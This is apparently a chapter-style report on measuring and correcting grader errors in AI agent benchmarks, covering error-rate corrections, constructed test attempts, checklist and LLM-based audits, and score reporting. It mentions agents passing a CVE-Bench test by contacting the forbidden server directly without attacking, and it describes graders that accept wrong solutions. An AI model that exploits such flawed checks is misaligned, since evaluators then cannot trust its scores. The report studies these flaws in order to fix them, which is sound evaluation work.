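Reusing the same error rates for every new agent would save a lot of labeling, but the rates may differ between agents. A stronger agent's failures may look more convincing than a weaker agent's, and its successes may take forms that the grader doesn't recognize. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of an old agent's failures but 40% of a new one's, and accepts 95% of both agents' successes. If the new agent's true success rate is 80%, its observed score is 84%. Correcting this score with the old error rates gives 87%, which is further from the true rate than the observed score was.

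Fiedler found the same problem in real data when correcting the judges' scores for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points under each method, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
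| Formula, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Using one set of error rates for both models made the comparison worse than no correction. Separate rates removed the false certainty, but in biology the interval was too wide to be useful because s − f was small for Gemma. PPI++ put the right model ahead in biology but tripled its lead, and its interval missed the true difference.

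Fiedler recommends estimating s − f for each model, and the difference between the models, before sharing error rates. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, sharing isn't justified. Sharing can be unsafe even if the interval includes zero, as it did in mathematics, where the shared correction produced a nine-point gap between two models that were practically tied.

Error rates may not carry over to other benchmarks either. *Reliability without Validity* ranked 21 judge models on three benchmarks, and some moved by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

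### Testing a grader without running an agent

Human labels come late, after agents have made their attempts. For *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues tested official graders on attempts they had constructed themselves. Where a task came with a reference solution, they derived four kinds of attempt from it:

- The reference solution itself, which must pass.
- An empty attempt, which must fail.
- A near miss, which must fail. They made these by removing one step or changing one value slightly.
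- An equivalent solution, which must pass. One way to make this is to add a harmless step, such as looking up a record.

They also graded everything three times to see whether any verdict changed, and removed individual checks from the grader to see whether the constructed attempts would reveal that a check was missing. Whenever a verdict differed from the expected one, a person decided whether the grader or the constructed attempt was wrong.

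On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues damaged the reference results in various ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 damaged versions. Only 10 of those 44, on 6 tasks, were false passes. The other 34 still met every requirement of the task, for example because the removed line had only printed a message, so counting all 44 as errors would have overstated the tests' error rate.

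Testing graders with near misses revealed weaknesses that empty attempts did not. On 33 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the grader rejected an empty attempt but accepted at least one near miss. On average, it rejected 53% of the near misses for those tasks. On DeepSWE, 36 of 106 graders gave full marks to the reference patch even after one block of its changes was removed. Datacurve's own estimate of DeepSWE's false passes was only 0.3%. Both figures could be right, because agents may rarely leave out the parts that the tests don't check.

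Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of professional tasks, each with its own grading program. The programs for its 82 public tasks that run without a display total about 43,000 lines. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the code and report suspected flaws, and a second model try to refute each report. Of 723 reports, 158 survived. Where possible, the researchers then built an attempt that should expose the flaw and ran the real grader on it. This confirmed that the graders for 27 of the 82 tasks accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a right one. Including the flaws they did not confirm this way would raise the number to 62 tasks.

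One of these graders checks a transaction-processing task by comparing five totals, so it gives full marks even if every transaction belongs to "unknown customer". Another accepts a survival analysis in which random numbers replace the survival times. A third is too strict and gives zero for standard SLURM syntax, the usual format for scheduling jobs on a computing cluster. Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 concerned graders that were too lenient and 29 concerned graders that were too strict. Zhang and colleagues did not re-grade real agents' attempts, so the 27 tasks are examples of possible grading errors and don't measure how often such errors occurred.

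Passing these tests doesn't prove that a grader is sound. On SWE-bench Verified, 138 of the 140 tasks tested passed, although OpenAI's audit had found flawed tests in at least 16% of the benchmark. The only constructed attempts were the reference patch, an empty patch and a damaged reference patch. None was an alternative correct solution, so they could not reveal tests that wrongly reject one.

The tests need so little code and computation that they can be run before every release. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) audits three benchmarks by replaying their scoring code, without calling a language model. The audit used a shared program of about 1,000 lines, plus fewer than 200 lines of code specific to each benchmark.

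### Audits across many benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items, according to ddkang in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. The items cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting. They include checks on whether agents are fully isolated from the answers, whether evidence supports a judge model's accuracy, and whether a program can solve each task automatically, which would show that the task is possible.

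Zhu and colleagues experimentally measured the effect of the flaws they found. On OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. KernelBench tested code on random numbers but never varied the size or memory layout of the data, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points. None of the ten benchmarks met every reporting item, and eight did not mention weaknesses in their design or implementation.

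Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench. They fixed the faulty check for database pauses and a flaw in the test for attacks that make a web application contact a forbidden server. Agents could pass this test by contacting the server directly, without attacking anything. They noticed the flaw because agents passed suspiciously often in trial runs, and blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10%. Together, the repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed.

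Applying a checklist by hand takes experts a long time, so several groups have tried to automate the work. BenchGuard (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*) gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software setup, and prompts it to look for contradictions between them. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, the instructions required a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grading script searched for a drug's ordinary name, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

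BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, including some that made tasks unsolvable, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. That result doesn't show how many defects BenchGuard missed. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, is a better test of this because experts had independently corrected 17 of the 50 tasks that BenchGuard examined. The combined reports of five models matched 83.3% of the 24 separate problems the experts had fixed. Auditing all 50 tasks cost less than $15. The models also reported other problems, which someone would have to check by hand.

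Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to apply a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their auditor estimates whether most of five experienced developers, given only the prompt, could produce a solution that passes the tests. It found major problems in 25.7% of tasks overall, 20.6% of agent tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks.

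Human reviewers checked a sample of 56 major findings. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. To estimate how much the auditor missed, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently decided to fix. The auditor had found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. False alarms make the 25.7% figure too high, and missed problems make it too low. If the 73% agreement rate and the 14-in-21 detection rate applied to every benchmark, the two errors would nearly cancel, and the real share would be about 28%.

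The result also depends on what counts as a major problem. On SWE-bench Pro, the auditor flagged major problems in 12% of tasks, while OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Including tasks with only minor problems raises the auditor's figure to 31%.

When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and the ranking of models changed. The higher scores are weak evidence that the removed tasks were faulty, because removing difficult but sound tasks also raises scores. For an agent that solves 350 of 500 tasks, removing 50 that it failed raises its score from 70% to 78%. Changes in rank are more informative because they mean that the flagged tasks did not affect all models equally.

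COBA, the auditing method in *AgentSuite* (2026), also compares the parts of a task with each other, using both fixed rules and a language model. *AgentSuite* reports that COBA closely matches expert reviewers on widely used agent benchmarks and that flawed tasks change the results of model evaluations.

All three automated methods work best for deciding what people should check. A model that reports flaws is itself a grader, so it too can raise false alarms and miss real flaws.

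### What a score report should contain

Most of the errors in published scores would have been easier to notice if the reports had included a few more numbers. The table shows an example report for the agent with 1,000 attempts. The grader version and costs are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Grader | Database comparison script, version 1.2 |
| Attempts graded | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Runs | One per task |
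| Observed score | 61% |
| Corrected score | 60%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 64% |
| Error rates | Accepts 95% of real successes and 11% of real failures |
| Source of error rates | 200 blind labels of this agent's attempts, half from passes and half from fails |
| Cost per attempt | $0.40 for the agent, $0.01 for grading |

The interval is slightly wider than the 4 points given earlier because it also accounts for the 1,000 tasks being a sample of those an agent might face. If each task is run several times, the evaluator should calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks, since attempts at the same task tend to have similar results.

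A judge model's version should include the exact model and prompt. Im found that both affected whether a judge was too strict or too lenient. Giving the judge the company's policy document had no effect on a weaker model, but made a stronger one stricter and no better at telling correct results from incorrect ones.

Reporting the share of attempts graded would reveal gaps like the one on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Readers can use the number of runs to judge how much of a small lead could be luck, and they need both error rates to see in which direction the grader errs. If the two rates are close together, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for an estimator that gives a better answer.

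Evaluators should report agent and grading costs separately, because grading can be a large expense, as it was for PaperBench. Anyone repeating an evaluation needs to know both costs in advance.
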